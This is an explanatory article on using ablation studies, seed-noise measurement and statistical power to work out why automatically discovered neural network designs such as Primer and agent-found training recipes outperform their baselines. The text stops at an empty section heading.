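# Ablation studies for finding out why machine-discovered designs work

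## What is a machine-discovered design, and what would explain it?

An ablation study in machine learning is an experiment in which researchers remove part of a system, retrain the system without it, and measure how much worse it performs. People who build neural networks by hand use these studies to check their own explanations of why a network works. An automated search can now produce a network architecture, an optimizer (the rule by which training adjusts a network's weights), a loss function or a whole training recipe that scores better than the human-written version it started from. The search gives no reason why this *discovered design* works better, so researchers have to find the reason afterwards through experiments such as ablation studies.

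The word "ablation" derives from the Latin for carrying away, and it reached computing by way of surgery. In the early nineteenth century, the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' nervous systems and observed which abilities the animals lost. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, borrowed the term in the 1970s for speech-recognition programs, because engineers had built every component of those programs but could not tell how much each one contributed. *AutoAblation* (Sheikholeslami, Meister and colleagues, 2021), a paper on software for running ablation studies in parallel, uses the notation C(M, {m}) for a model M trained without the components listed in {m}, and defines a study as a set of such configurations. Unlike Flourens, who operated on animals that had grown up with the part in place, the researcher trains a new network that never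 had it.

### How an automated search works

A search needs a *search space* (the set of designs it may produce), a way to propose candidates from that space, a score, and a rule for deciding which candidates to keep. Searches differ most in the size of the space and in how they explore it.

One family evolves programs. *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) searched for a version of the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, that needs less computation. The candidates were short programs in TensorFlow, Google's library for numerical computing. Each program described one block of a network, and the researchers stacked that block several times. A program is a list of instructions, each of which names an operation (add, take a logarithm, multiply two matrices) and its arguments, such as earlier results, a constant or an output size. There are no larger operations,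 so even self-attention, which a Transformer uses to relate the words of a text to one another, is built from small instructions that a mutation can disturb.

To make a new candidate, the search copies an existing program and applies one random mutation, which may delete or insert an instruction, swap two of them, or change an argument or a constant. The score is perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word, after a fixed amount of computing time. The goal was a good result after 24 hours of training on Google's TPU chips, but So and colleagues gave each candidate seven hours at most and stopped the weaker half at each of four checkpoints, so the average candidate took little more than an hour. A shorter run that stands in for the full one is called a *proxy run*. After about 25,000 candidates, they retrained the best hundred and chose the winner among those. They also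 had to start the population from copies of the Transformer, because 78% of random programs of the same length were too numerically unstable to train for more than five minutes.

Neural architecture search over cells explores a much more restricted space. A cell is a small graph of operations, and the full network repeats it many times. In the most influential of these spaces, DARTS (for Differentiable Architecture Search), a cell has two inputs and four intermediate nodes. Each node takes input from exactly two earlier points and applies one of seven operations to each input, such as a convolution, a pooling step or a skip connection that passes its input on unchanged. In *On Redundancy and Diversity in Cell-Based Neural Architecture Search*, Wan, Ru and colleagues (2022) calculate that node number k can choose among k(k+1)/2 pairs of earlier points and 7² pairs of operations, which gives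 about 10⁹ possible cells over the four nodes. An architecture needs two cells, a "normal" cell for most of its depth and a "reduce" cell at two places along the way, so there are about 10¹⁸ architectures. Researchers have applied many kinds of search method to this space, and they usually score the results by accuracy on a standard set of images.

In the newest family, a language model proposes the designs. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy published *autoresearch*, a small program for training a language model, with instructions for a coding agent. The agent may change only one file, which contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop. It makes a change, trains for five minutes, measures the loss on held-out text in bits per byte, and keeps the change only if the loss has fallen. It runs about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred a night. The search space is any code the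 agent can write in that file, with no list of permitted operations. Each change to the code is an *edit*, and the discovered design is the starting file plus every edit the agent kept.

### Readable code, missing reason

So and colleagues started their search from a Transformer block that takes 39 lines when written in its smallest instructions. The search returned a design called Primer, which takes 55. Anyone who knows TensorFlow can read those 55 lines and state exactly what they compute, but not why a network built from them learns faster than one built from the original 39.

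Someone who designs by hand usually adds a part because they believe it will have some effect, and the paper that introduces the design credits the gain to that part. The belief may be wrong, but other people can test it. When a search adds a part by random mutation, there is no such belief to test. Wan and colleagues complain that architectures found by search come with no comparable claim, and that researchers often compare them by final score alone, though training settings and noise can change that score more than the architecture does.

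A language-model agent can supply a fluent justification for any edit it proposes, but the loop tests only the edit. If the edit lowers the loss, the loop keeps it, even if the agent proposed it for a bad reason.

It is also unsafe to infer why a design works from how it looks. Wijaya (2026), in *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design*, ran a version of Karpathy's loop on drug-like molecules written as strings of characters, on protein sequences and on English text. The agent arrived at recognisably different architectures for the three kinds of data, but when Wijaya moved the 41 innovations across, every one of them worked on the other kinds of data with less than 1% degradation. Wijaya concludes that the differences reflect the path each search happened to take, so it would have been a mistake to explain them by the chemistry of the molecules. The models were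 small (about 8.6 million weights) and trained for five minutes, so larger ones might still show real differences between the domains.

A machine-discovered design is short and legible, and the puzzle is why training with it ends at a lower loss than training with the baseline. This differs from the better-known puzzle of what a trained network's weights are doing, which nobody can say in detail. Weights are millions or billions of numbers set by training, and research on them asks how one finished network gets from input to output. The question about a design covers all the networks that the design or the baseline could produce, under different random starts and on different data. Answering it therefore requires retraining. Switching off a part inside a finished network shows how much that network relies on it, but a network trained without the part from the beginning might have performed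 well.

### How useless parts get in

Primer multiplies some of its hidden states (the intermediate numbers that pass from one step of a network to the next) by −1.12. No theory of neural networks gives a reason to use that number. When So and colleagues tested the multiplication, they found that it neither helped nor hurt, and they dropped it from the version they went on to study.

Such a number comes from random mutation of an existing constant. The Transformer that the search started from contains a multiplication by about 0.12, the customary scaling inside self-attention. Programs in this search keep their constants in a shared bank of two values, and their instructions point to that bank, so one mutation changes a value everywhere it is used. The mutation replaces the old constant c with c × 10^X + Y, where X and Y are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard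 deviation 1. A draw with X near 0 and Y near −1.24 turns 0.12 into about −1.12. Because the draws are random, the new constant need not have any meaning. The change is probably harmless because the learned weights next to the multiplier can grow, shrink or change sign during training to compensate.

A *component* is any separable difference between a discovered design and its baseline. A component is *load-bearing* if removing it worsens the result by more than chance variation, and *inert* if removing it has no measurable effect. Whether a component counts as inert depends on the measurement, since a more precise experiment may detect a small effect where a rough one found none. The −1.12 is inert, and searches collect components like it for several reasons.

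Inheritance is the simplest explanation. A child program in an evolutionary search receives everything its parent had. If a good program's child gets a neutral mutation, it scores about as well as its parent, so it is about as likely to have offspring. If one of those offspring then gains a useful mutation and takes over the population, the neutral mutation spreads with it. The same thing happens in a single step when an agent makes two changes in one edit and only one of them helps.

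The other main explanation is luck. Two training runs of the same design end at slightly different scores if they use different random seeds, the numbers that determine the initial weights and the order of the data. This variation is called *seed noise*. Suppose an agent makes a hundred edits in a night, none of which has any real effect on performance, and keeps an edit whenever its score beats the best so far. Among n scores drawn from the same distribution, the chance that the latest is the best is 1/n. Counting the unmodified file as run number 1, the expected number of apparent improvements is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101, or about 4.2. Fixing the seed doesn't solve the problem, because almost any edit changes the arithmetic during training, so the new run is in effect another random draw.

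Short training runs make scores less reliable. So and colleagues placed no checkpoint before ten minutes of training because they found earlier scores too noisy. Even without noise, a proxy run can mislead when a component speeds up the first minutes of training but makes no difference by the end. Wijaya trained 20 architectures for both five minutes and two hours, and the two rankings agreed only moderately (rank correlation 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement).

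An inert component tends to stay in a program once it is there, because removing it brings no gain. The time limit in the Primer search penalises slow instructions, but multiplying by a constant takes almost no time. The search also compares each mutated program with its parent and mutates again if the two compute exactly the same graph of operations. This check catches a change whose result is never used, but it misses the multiplication by −1.12, which changes the computation without changing the quality.

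The rules of a cell space require some of the padding. A valid DARTS cell, for example, must contain eight operations whether or not all eight are useful. Wan and colleagues took 30 good architectures, each with sixteen operations across two cells, and disabled the operations one after another, starting with those they had estimated to matter least. On average, they had to disable six of the sixteen before accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount.

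### Four meanings of "why does it work?"

Someone who asks why a discovered design works may want to know any of these things:

1. Which of its components does it need?
2. Which of its components would be enough by themselves?
3. Does the credit belong to the search, or to the space it searched?
4. By what mechanism do the components act?

So and colleagues tested both whether Primer needs each of its modifications and whether each one helps on its own. They removed each modification from Primer in turn (a *leave-one-out ablation*) and also added each one alone to an ordinary Transformer (an *insertion study*). If the parts of a design acted independently, both tests would give the same answer, but the answers differ when parts depend on each other. Suppose that either of two components will keep training stable. Removing one does no damage because the other is still there, so a leave-one-out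 ablation makes both look inert, although each helps when added alone. If a component works only alongside another, removing it hurts, but adding it alone to the baseline does nothing.

Working out how much the search contributed requires studying the whole procedure, not just dissecting the winning design. If nearly every design in a search space is good, even a poor search will find a good one. Wan and colleagues found something close to this in the DARTS space, where randomly sampled cells matched or beat those found by sophisticated methods once the sampling followed a few simple constraints. In Primer's space, by contrast, most random programs cannot train, so the search did contribute, though part of the result is due to the working Transformer it started from. Wijaya tested the search's contribution by comparing four conditions: the agent with full freedom, random sampling of architectures,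 an agent allowed to adjust only hyperparameters (numerical settings such as the learning rate), and the unmodified baseline. Comparing the full agent with the restricted one measures the benefit of being free to change the architecture. Comparing the full agent with random sampling is meant to measure the benefit of the language model's guidance, but this comparison is less clean because the random sampler chose from a short list of architectures and did not change the hyperparameters.

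Most people who ask why a design works want to know its mechanism, which removing parts reveals only indirectly. Flourens could show that an animal lost an ability when he removed a piece of its brain, and still not know how that piece had produced the ability. Ablating a discovered design has much the same limitation. It narrows 55 lines of code to the few that need explaining, but explaining them takes a hypothesis about what they do during training and an experiment that could prove it wrong.

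## How is the contribution of one part measured?

To measure what one component contributes, a researcher first lists every difference between the discovered design and its baseline. If an agent produced the design, the edits it kept already form this list. For an evolved program, the researcher compares it with the baseline line by line and treats lines that only work together as one component. The researcher then builds versions of the design that each lack one component, trains each version from scratch with several random seeds, and checks whether the score changes by more than it varies between seeds. Choices such as what to put in place of a missing component or whether to adjust the learning rate can make the same component look important or useless.

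### Leave-one-out and insertion effects

Write f(x, s) for the score of design x after training with seed s, where higher is better, and F(x) for the average of f(x, s) over all seeds. Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, point out that a search has only single noisy values of f to go on, while an honest claim about a design has to concern F. Let B be the baseline, D the discovered design and i one of its components. The two effects are then:

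- leave-one-out effect: Lᵢ = F(D) − F(D without i)
- insertion effect: Iᵢ = F(B with i) − F(B)

Where lower scores are better, as with loss, both subtractions are reversed so that a positive effect always means the component helps. Lᵢ is the performance lost by leaving the component out, so it matters to someone who wants to simplify the finished design. Iᵢ matters to someone who wants to add a single idea to an existing system.

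Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures*, ran an insertion study on designs that coding agents had found for controlling robots. The designs are programs connecting ready-made language and vision models, so nothing needs retraining, and repeated passes over the same tasks take the place of seeds. The baseline, a navigation program called MapGPT, succeeded on 39.4% of tasks. One search returned a version with three edits that succeeded on 46.0%, a gain of 6.6 points. When each edit was added to the baseline by itself, tolerance for small elevation errors raised success by 5.2 points, new decision rules lowered it by 0.2, and tags recording the robot's history lowered it by 3.6.

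These insertion effects add up to 1.4 points, well short of 6.6. The history tags may hurt the baseline but be harmless, or even helpful, when combined with the other two edits. Chance may also explain part of the gap, since each figure averages only three passes. Removing the tags from the full version would help show which explanation is right, because it measures their effect in the design someone would actually use.

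Zhou and colleagues measured these effects on tasks that the search had never used, to guard against edits that the search had kept by luck. On another navigation program, a search found a design that gained 4.0 points on the search's tasks and lost 9.0 on new ones. The insertion study traced most of the loss to one edit, a vote among three samples from the model, which lowered the score by 7.0 points by itself.

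For the same reason, a researcher can't replace new runs with averages of the scores in the search's log. *ABLATOR* (Fostiropoulos and Itti, 2023), a paper on software for large ablation studies, compared five optimizers using random sampling and a guided search with the same budget. Random sampling tried each optimizer in about 20% of its trials. The guided search used 76% of its trials on one optimizer that did well early, and the other four scored worse than they had under random sampling because the search had barely explored the settings that suit them.

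### What takes the place of a removed part

If the search changed a number, the researcher restores the baseline's number, and if it added something new, the researcher can delete it. The choice is harder when the search swapped one part for another, such as a network's activation function, the nonlinear step between layers. Deleting the new function lets neighbouring layers collapse into a single linear operation, so the score will probably fall badly whichever function the search picked. That result shows only that the network needs some activation function. To measure the effect of the swap, the researcher has to put the old function back.

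Deleting a layer can also change the size of the data that reaches the next one. The software by Sheikholeslami and colleagues handles this in some cases by passing random numbers through the altered model to find the new sizes. The next layer then has a different number of weights, so the altered model differs from the original in two places.

Fostiropoulos and Itti recommend keeping every variant in one codebase, with a switch for each component. Separate copies of the code develop unintended differences, and even a change in the order of matrix multiplications can affect performance.

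### Equal size, equal compute, equal tuning

Removing a layer also removes weights and computation, so the score may fall simply because the network is now too small. The researcher can test this by widening the remaining layers until the number of weights is the same as before. If every variant trains for the same number of steps, the experiment measures a component's benefit without counting the time it takes to run. Under a fixed time limit, like the five minutes in Karpathy's *autoresearch*, removing a slow component leaves room for more steps, so the experiment takes that time into account. A component can therefore improve the score when steps are fixed but make no difference when time is fixed. Fostiropoulos and Itti warn that leaving out runs that crash for lack of memory biases the results towards smaller models.

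Removing a component can change which learning rate works best. Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, part of a guide to tuning neural networks, calls the learning rate a "nuisance" hyperparameter in a comparison between networks of different depths, because the best rate depends on the architecture and the comparison is fair only if each network gets its own. In an ablation, the search settled on a learning rate with the component present, and that rate may be too high or too low without it. The loss in performance caused by the wrong rate is then counted as part of the component's contribution, an error that a few more runs at other rates would have fixed.

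The best weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) also depends on the optimizer. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that Lion, an optimizer discovered by automated search, works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while the standard optimizer AdamW works best with about 0.1. Swapping one for the other without changing the weight decay would put one of them at a disadvantage.

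An ablation without retuning tests whether the recipe as written depends on the component, while an ablation with retuning tests whether someone could do equally well without it. Both are legitimate, but the second is usually more relevant to why the design works. When retuning means picking the best of five learning rates, part of the winning score will be due to luck, so the researcher should choose the rate with one set of seeds and measure the effect with another.

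A poorly tuned baseline inflates the gains measured against it. Wen and colleagues took a training recipe that several papers on new optimizers had used for comparison and changed only its learning rate. On a model with 100 million weights, this made training with AdamW up to twice as fast, as large a gain as many of those papers had claimed for their new optimizers. When they tuned every optimizer carefully, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times for a model with 1.2 billion weights. They also found that the ranking of two optimizers can flip late in training, as the learning rate falls, so they compared only finished runs.

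*A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* (2021) re-examined a claim that the optimizer LAMB beats the older Adam when each training step uses a very large batch of text. With Adam properly tuned, its loss at one such batch size was 1.277, lower than LAMB's 1.342. Similarly, if the baseline for a discovered design has a bad learning rate, some of the design's components may only compensate for it, but an insertion study will still make them look valuable.

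### Measuring the seed noise

To measure seed noise, the researcher trains one unchanged design K times with different seeds and takes the standard deviation of the scores, σ = √(Σ(fⱼ − f̄)² / (K − 1)), where f̄ is their average. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes these runs as the experiment's control condition, because they show how much scores vary when the design stays the same. In that project, the spread was about twice as large as the usual error bar, which reflects only the limited number of test questions. More test questions don't make up for missing training runs, so *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) counts seeds rather than test questions as its units of replication.

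The noise varies widely between experiments. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 0.008 in the loss of a language model with 300 million weights. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), which adapts image models to new tasks from a few examples, reports a standard deviation averaging 28% of the score. Every entry in that paper's ablation tables comes from a single run, so it recommends treating differences of less than about one point as ties.

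An ablation in *Verdict* (2026), a paper on a model that chooses among written options, shows that a single run can be very misleading. Without a component that lets the model compare the options, accuracy was 0.767 with one seed and 0.758 with another. With the component, the same seeds gave 0.550 and 0.769. A researcher who had run only the first seed would have concluded that the component greatly reduces accuracy, even though accuracy improved slightly with the second.

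Measuring σ for a very large model may take too much compute. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes a substitute that needs less, the variation in score among the last few saved copies of the model from a single training run. These copies all share one seed, so a researcher who uses this substitute assumes that their variation tracks the variation between seeds.

### How many seeds are enough

Suppose a researcher trains the full design and the version without component i with n seeds each, and the seed noise of both has standard deviation σ. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). By convention, the difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction, which happens by chance 5% of the time when the component has no effect. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect δ must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 +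 0.84). Setting δ = 2.8σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives n ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)².

| True effect of the component | Seeds for each version | Training runs in total |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 16 | 32 |
| σ/2 | 63 | 126 |
| σ/4 | 252 | 504 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many runs. An exact calculation, which accounts for estimating the seed noise σ from the same runs, adds about one seed per version. With only three seeds per version, the effect must be about three times the seed noise for the researcher to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

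Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, demonstrated a false positive and the risk of a false negative, using programs that learn to control a simulated running animal. They first compared two copies of the same code, with five seeds each, and found a significant difference (p = 0.031). They then compared two algorithms that did differ, and calculated that five seeds gave a 51% chance of missing a difference as large as the one they had observed. Ten seeds reduced that chance to 19%.

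Planning the number of seeds requires an estimate of σ, and small pilot studies tend to underestimate it. Colas and colleagues give an example in which an unlucky but not unusual pilot of five runs would lead a researcher to plan seven seeds when the comparison needs 17. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs.

Running both versions with the same seeds and analysing the difference seed by seed can reduce the number of runs needed. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate the standard deviation of those differences, which determines how many seeds to use. Pairing runs by seed helps only if a given seed tends to push both versions the same way, and this is doubtful in network training. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the order of the data varied, and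 0.0072 when only the order varied. Fixing the initial weights therefore removed little of the noise, and a change to the design also disturbs training.

Testing many components raises the risk of a false alarm. If ten components all do nothing and the researcher tests each independently at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Colas and colleagues recommend correcting for this. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. This makes real effects harder to detect, so the study needs still more seeds.

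Since too few seeds can make any component appear to have no effect, the researcher should also report the largest benefit consistent with the data. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) does this for a constraint on a language model's weights that seemed to add no benefit to a simpler one. At three training budgets, the 95% intervals ruled out improvements in loss greater than 0.0049, 0.0023 and 0.0003, respectively. Someone who cares only about improvements of at least 0.01 can therefore leave the constraint out.

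### An audit from start to finish

Jain and Linares added an audit to a search run by a language-model agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent adjusts the training script of a small network that steers a spacecraft. The network learns by imitating a solver that computes near-perfect trajectories. The agent may change only a dozen listed settings, such as the number of example trajectories, the learning rate and the width of the network.

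In the docking problem, the spacecraft starts 40 to 110 metres from another craft and must reach a point on that craft's opposite side without entering a sphere of radius 5 metres around the craft. The score is the average final distance from the docking point in metres, plus ten times the fraction of time spent inside the sphere. Lower scores are better, and the target is 0.7. A policy is feasible only if it docks from at least 80% of the test positions and never enters the sphere. After 23 experiments, the agent's best single run scored 0.33.

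The audit first measures the seed noise. Ten runs of the baseline averaged 8.45, with a standard deviation σ of 1.55. The audit then retrains the best few candidates with seeds that the search had not used. The network that had scored 0.33 was erratic, averaging 0.61 with a standard deviation of 0.24. A wider network scored 0.38 ± 0.07 over ten fresh seeds, and Jain and Linares chose it instead.

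To pass the acceptance gate, a candidate must beat the baseline's average by at least 2σ and be feasible with every seed. The wider network was feasible with all ten, and its margin was (8.45 − 0.38)/1.55, or 5.2σ. The gate is strict because σ describes the spread of single runs, and averages over ten runs vary much less. If both designs had the same noise, 2σ would be about 4.5 standard errors of the difference between their averages, and a real improvement of 1σ would nearly always fail. Ten seeds leave σ uncertain (the 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 2.8, if the scores follow a normal distribution), but the wider network would pass even at the upper end.

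Once a design has passed, the audit resets each edit to the baseline's value in turn and retrains with one seed. If the score worsens by at least σ, the edit stays. Otherwise the audit trains with a second seed and decides on the average of the two:

- If the score has moved by less than 0.5σ either way, the edit goes, as inert.
- If the score has improved by more than that, the edit goes, and the audit flags a possible interaction.
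- If the score has worsened by between 0.5σ and σ, the edit stays, as a precaution.

Finally, the audit retrains the pruned recipe with fresh seeds and accepts it only if it still passes the 2σ gate and meets the target. This catches edits that seem to have no effect individually but matter together, as happened on the paper's other problem, a rendezvous without an obstacle.

On the docking problem, only the edits to the number of example trajectories and the length of training mattered individually. Undoing the trajectory edit alone sent the score back to about 6.6. Batch size, weight decay, learning rate, width and depth showed no individual effect. A recipe with just the two edits that mattered beat the baseline by about five standard deviations, met the target and was feasible with every seed.

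The learning rate originally counted as load-bearing, when Jain and Linares had measured the seed noise σ over fewer than ten seeds. When they measured it again over ten, the learning rate no longer counted. The rule's thresholds are multiples of σ, so an estimate of σ that is too low makes weak effects look load-bearing. Colas and colleagues showed that small samples tend to give low estimates, which is probably why the first result was different.

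The final threshold may be too coarse, because it uses the baseline's noise, 1.55, although the audited design varies by only 0.07. If undoing an edit raised the score from 0.38 to 1.15, well above the target, the edit would still count as inert. Jain and Linares acknowledge that the wider network and the tuned learning rate improve the average score and its consistency. "Inert" in this audit therefore means that the effect is small compared with the difference between a policy that can't dock and one that can.

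The comparison is also not matched for data or compute. The baseline had fewer examples to imitate and trained for less time, and the two edits the gain depends on are adding examples and training longer. The audit establishes that the gain is real. The distilled recipe shows that the default network docks well with those two changes, so most of the gain required no new architecture.

The docking policy needs a safety filter, which corrects any thrust command that would take the spacecraft into the sphere. The agent kept this filter on throughout, so it was never among the edits considered for removal. Only a separate random search over the same settings showed that the filter mattered, because every policy trained with it off entered the sphere.

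## How far can a discovered architecture be cut down?

In 2021, So and colleagues reduced Primer from a 55-line program to an ordinary Transformer with two changes, and the reduced version trained about as well as the fuller one. They chose the two changes mainly through insertion and leave-one-out studies in two codebases. Most later papers on architectures found by language-model agents have not done the same.

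### What the search returned

The search began with a Transformer divided into subprograms, one for each familiar concept, such as self-attention, normalization or the activation function. A mutation inside a subprogram takes effect wherever the program calls that subprogram. The two changes that mattered most make each training step slightly slower, but they did better under the search's fixed time limit because the model learned more from each step.

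So and colleagues sorted the differences between Primer and the Transformer into seven modifications that might matter and a remainder that they called extraneous. The lines that Primer repeats for each attention projection include both kinds. One line raises every number below −0.57 to −0.57, and no later line uses the result. The next line is the Transformer's own projection. It is followed by a convolution, which is one of the two most valuable modifications in the program, and then by the inert multiplication by −1.12.

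The remainder also includes a hyperbolic tangent applied to the attention weights, and a change to how many times a block adds the output of attention to its input, which is twice in Primer instead of once as in the Transformer. The learned weights can offset this doubling, just as they can offset the −1.12.

### Squared ReLU and the convolution

Each Transformer block contains a feed-forward part, which processes every position in the text separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a weight matrix to get a longer vector, applies an activation function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The original Transformer uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Primer squares the result:

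FF(x) = W₂ · (max(0, W₁x + b₁))² + b₂

Squaring ReLU's output turns the inputs −2, 0.5 and 3 into 0, 0.25 and 9, where ReLU alone would give 0, 0.5 and 3. The change adds no weights and takes one line of code in most codebases.

Squared ReLU is close to ReGLU, an activation that people had already designed. ReGLU multiplies two projections of the same input, Ux and max(0, Vx), and equals squared ReLU when the matrices U and V are equal. In a comparison on C4, a large collection of web text, So and colleagues found that squared ReLU gave better results than ReGLU and similar functions, although it needs one matrix instead of two.

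The convolution is part of self-attention. For each position, the network computes three different projections of that position's vector, called the query, the key and the value. It weights earlier positions by comparing their keys with the query, then averages their values using those weights. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own projections. The Transformer that the search started from had eight heads, and each query, key and value had 64 numbers, or channels.

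Primer takes each projection and mixes it with the same projection at the two preceding positions. If z(t, c) is channel c of the projection at position t, the new value is:

z′(t, c) = w₀(c) · z(t, c) + w₁(c) · z(t−1, c) + w₂(c) · z(t−2, c)

Each channel has its own three learned weights and does not mix with other channels, which makes the convolution "depthwise". Queries, keys and values have separate weights, as do the heads. Positions before the start of the text count as zeros, and the formula excludes later positions because they include the word the model has to predict. With 512 channels each for queries, keys and values, the convolution adds 4,608 weights per block, or about 28,000 in a six-block model that has 35 million in total.

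So and colleagues also varied the convolution to find out which of its features mattered. Wider convolutions did not help and sometimes hurt. Ordinary convolutions, which mix channels, did not help either. Putting the convolution before the projection rather than after it raised perplexity from 34.26 to 34.34. That difference is smaller than the spread they report for either figure, so the order may not matter.

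### Adding and removing each modification

So and colleagues ran the search in Tensor2Tensor, a Google library for training Transformers. They ran the insertion and leave-one-out studies both there and in T5, another Google codebase. The models in these studies had about 35 million weights and were trained on LM1B, the collection of news sentences used in the search.

Perplexities from the two codebases aren't comparable, because the codebases split text into different units. The plain Transformer scores 35.44 in one and 23.30 in the other on the same collection. The researchers therefore divided each change by the baseline. With P_b for the perplexity of the baseline and P_m for that of the modified model, the effects are:

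- insertion: (P_b − P_m) / P_b, where the baseline is the Transformer
- removal: (P_m − P_b) / P_b, where the baseline is Primer

As before, a positive value means the modification helps. Adding the convolution alone to the Transformer in Tensor2Tensor lowered perplexity from 35.44 to 34.26, a normalized effect of 3.3%.

Only squared ReLU, the convolution and a wider feed-forward part helped in both studies and both codebases. The search had widened the feed-forward part by shrinking the vector at each position from 512 numbers to 384 and enlarging the feed-forward part's inner vector from 2,048 to 4,608, which made the inner vector twelve times as long as the vector at each position instead of four. This helped a great deal at 35 million weights but less in larger models, and So and colleagues therefore left it out of the models they named Primer.

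The other four modifications had less consistent effects:

- Primer computes the query by multiplying the key by a further matrix, where the Transformer computes both from the input. This generally made the results worse.
- It normalizes the feed-forward part's output, where the usual practice is to normalize its input. This helped in some cases.
- It multiplies the attention weights by learned numbers. This lowered perplexity on texts of fixed length, but it doesn't work when the length varies, so the researchers removed it too.
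- It changes the formula for layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard spread. So and colleagues found that this was "not always effective".

A line of algebra makes the last result less surprising. Layer normalization subtracts the mean μ from the numbers in a vector and divides by the square root of the average of (x − μ)². Primer uses the average of x(x − μ) instead. Multiplied out, both averages equal the average of x² minus μ², which is the variance, so the two formulas give the same result except for rounding. The search's check for duplicates does no algebra, so it missed this. Unless a codebase's own normalization differed from the standard formula, any effect of this modification must have come from rounding or chance, and an effect of similar size for another modification would deserve little trust.

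### Primer-EZ

So and colleagues call a Transformer with only squared ReLU and the convolution Primer-EZ. Written in the small instructions that the search used, it has 43 lines, including one added for the squaring and three for the convolutions. The table gives perplexity on the search task, with the reported ranges. Training time is equal within each row. "Gain kept" is Primer-EZ's improvement over the Transformer divided by Primer's.

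| Codebase and hardware | Transformer | Primer | Primer-EZ | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor2Tensor, TPUs | 35.44 ± 0.30 | 33.77 ± 0.15 | 33.53 ± 0.09 | 114% |
| Tensor2Tensor, V100 GPUs | 37.19 ± 0.07 | 35.06 ± 0.15 | 35.16 ± 0.13 | 95% |
| T5, TPUs | 23.30 ± 0.02 | 22.71 ± 0.03 | 22.62 ± 0.02 | 115% |

Primer-EZ is slightly better than Primer on TPUs in both codebases and slightly worse on V100s, where the gap is smaller than the reported ranges. On C4, with models of 110 million weights, both ended at 19.07, compared with 19.82 for the Transformer.

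Each of the two changes also seems to help on its own. Removing squared ReLU from Primer-EZ, which leaves the Transformer with only the convolution, raises perplexity from 33.53 to 34.26. When So and colleagues tested squared ReLU by itself in the Synthesizer, a Transformer variant whose attention needs less compute, it lowered perplexity on C4 from 20.35 to 19.55.

The comparison with the plain Transformer overstates the advantage of both versions of Primer, because people had improved the Transformer by hand before 2021. A version with three of those improvements, called Transformer++, scored 34.87 in Tensor2Tensor, which reduces the advantage of Primer-EZ from 1.91 to 1.34. On the other hand, every model used training settings that earlier work had tuned for the Transformer, and Primer might have done better with settings tuned for it.

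The "Primer" in the table already lacks some of what was in the program that the search returned: the wider feed-forward part, the learned numbers in attention and the extraneous lines. The table shows that three further modifications could also be removed with no net loss in performance: the shared projection for queries and keys, the placement of the normalization, and its formula. The change to the formula has no effect, by algebra, but the shared projection generally hurts and the placement sometimes helps, so removing both may have removed a small loss and a small gain that cancelled out. For their largest experiment, with 1.9 billion weights, So and colleagues removed the shared projection and kept the normalization changes.

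A search can be worthwhile even if only a few of the changes it finds are useful. An earlier search by David So and two colleagues produced a Transformer variant called the Evolved Transformer. That search arranged ready-made blocks in a fixed order and could not alter their contents, so it could not have squared a ReLU or put a convolution between a projection and the attention that uses it. In T5, the Evolved Transformer scored 23.08 on the search task, and Primer-EZ scored 22.62. The later search worked with small instructions, which let it find the squared ReLU and the added convolution but also led it to add other changes that didn't help.

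### What choosing by transfer can miss

So and colleagues wanted changes that others could easily adopt, so their main criterion was whether a modification helped in both codebases. This is a sensible guard against choosing modifications that only help in one implementation. Tensor2Tensor and T5 split text and represent word order differently, so a modification that relied on either detail of one codebase would probably have failed in the other.

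But both codebases used the Adafactor optimizer with the same learning-rate schedule, and both tests used the same text and model size. A modification that depended on any of these could still pass both tests. The wider feed-forward part did, for example, but proved less useful in larger models. Testing in the two codebases alone would have selected three changes, and tests at other model sizes reduced these to two.

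The criterion can also discard part of the explanation. The search that produced Primer ran in Tensor2Tensor, with small models and short texts. A modification that helped only under those conditions is no use to anyone else, but it is still part of the reason Primer beat 25,000 other programs. The wider feed-forward part and the learned numbers in attention both helped on the search task, but So and colleagues dropped them for good practical reasons. Primer-EZ is therefore a better guide to what to copy than to why Primer won.

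An insertion study can also miss a part that works only alongside another. Comparing Primer-EZ with Primer partly guards against this, because losing a valuable combination would make Primer-EZ perform worse, unless removing something harmful offset the loss. So and colleagues recommend trying Primer-EZ first and then the full Primer, which they say can do better in Tensor2Tensor and in a third codebase, Lingvo. Of the Tensor2Tensor results in the table, only those on V100s favor the full Primer, and only by 0.10.

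### Architectures found by agents

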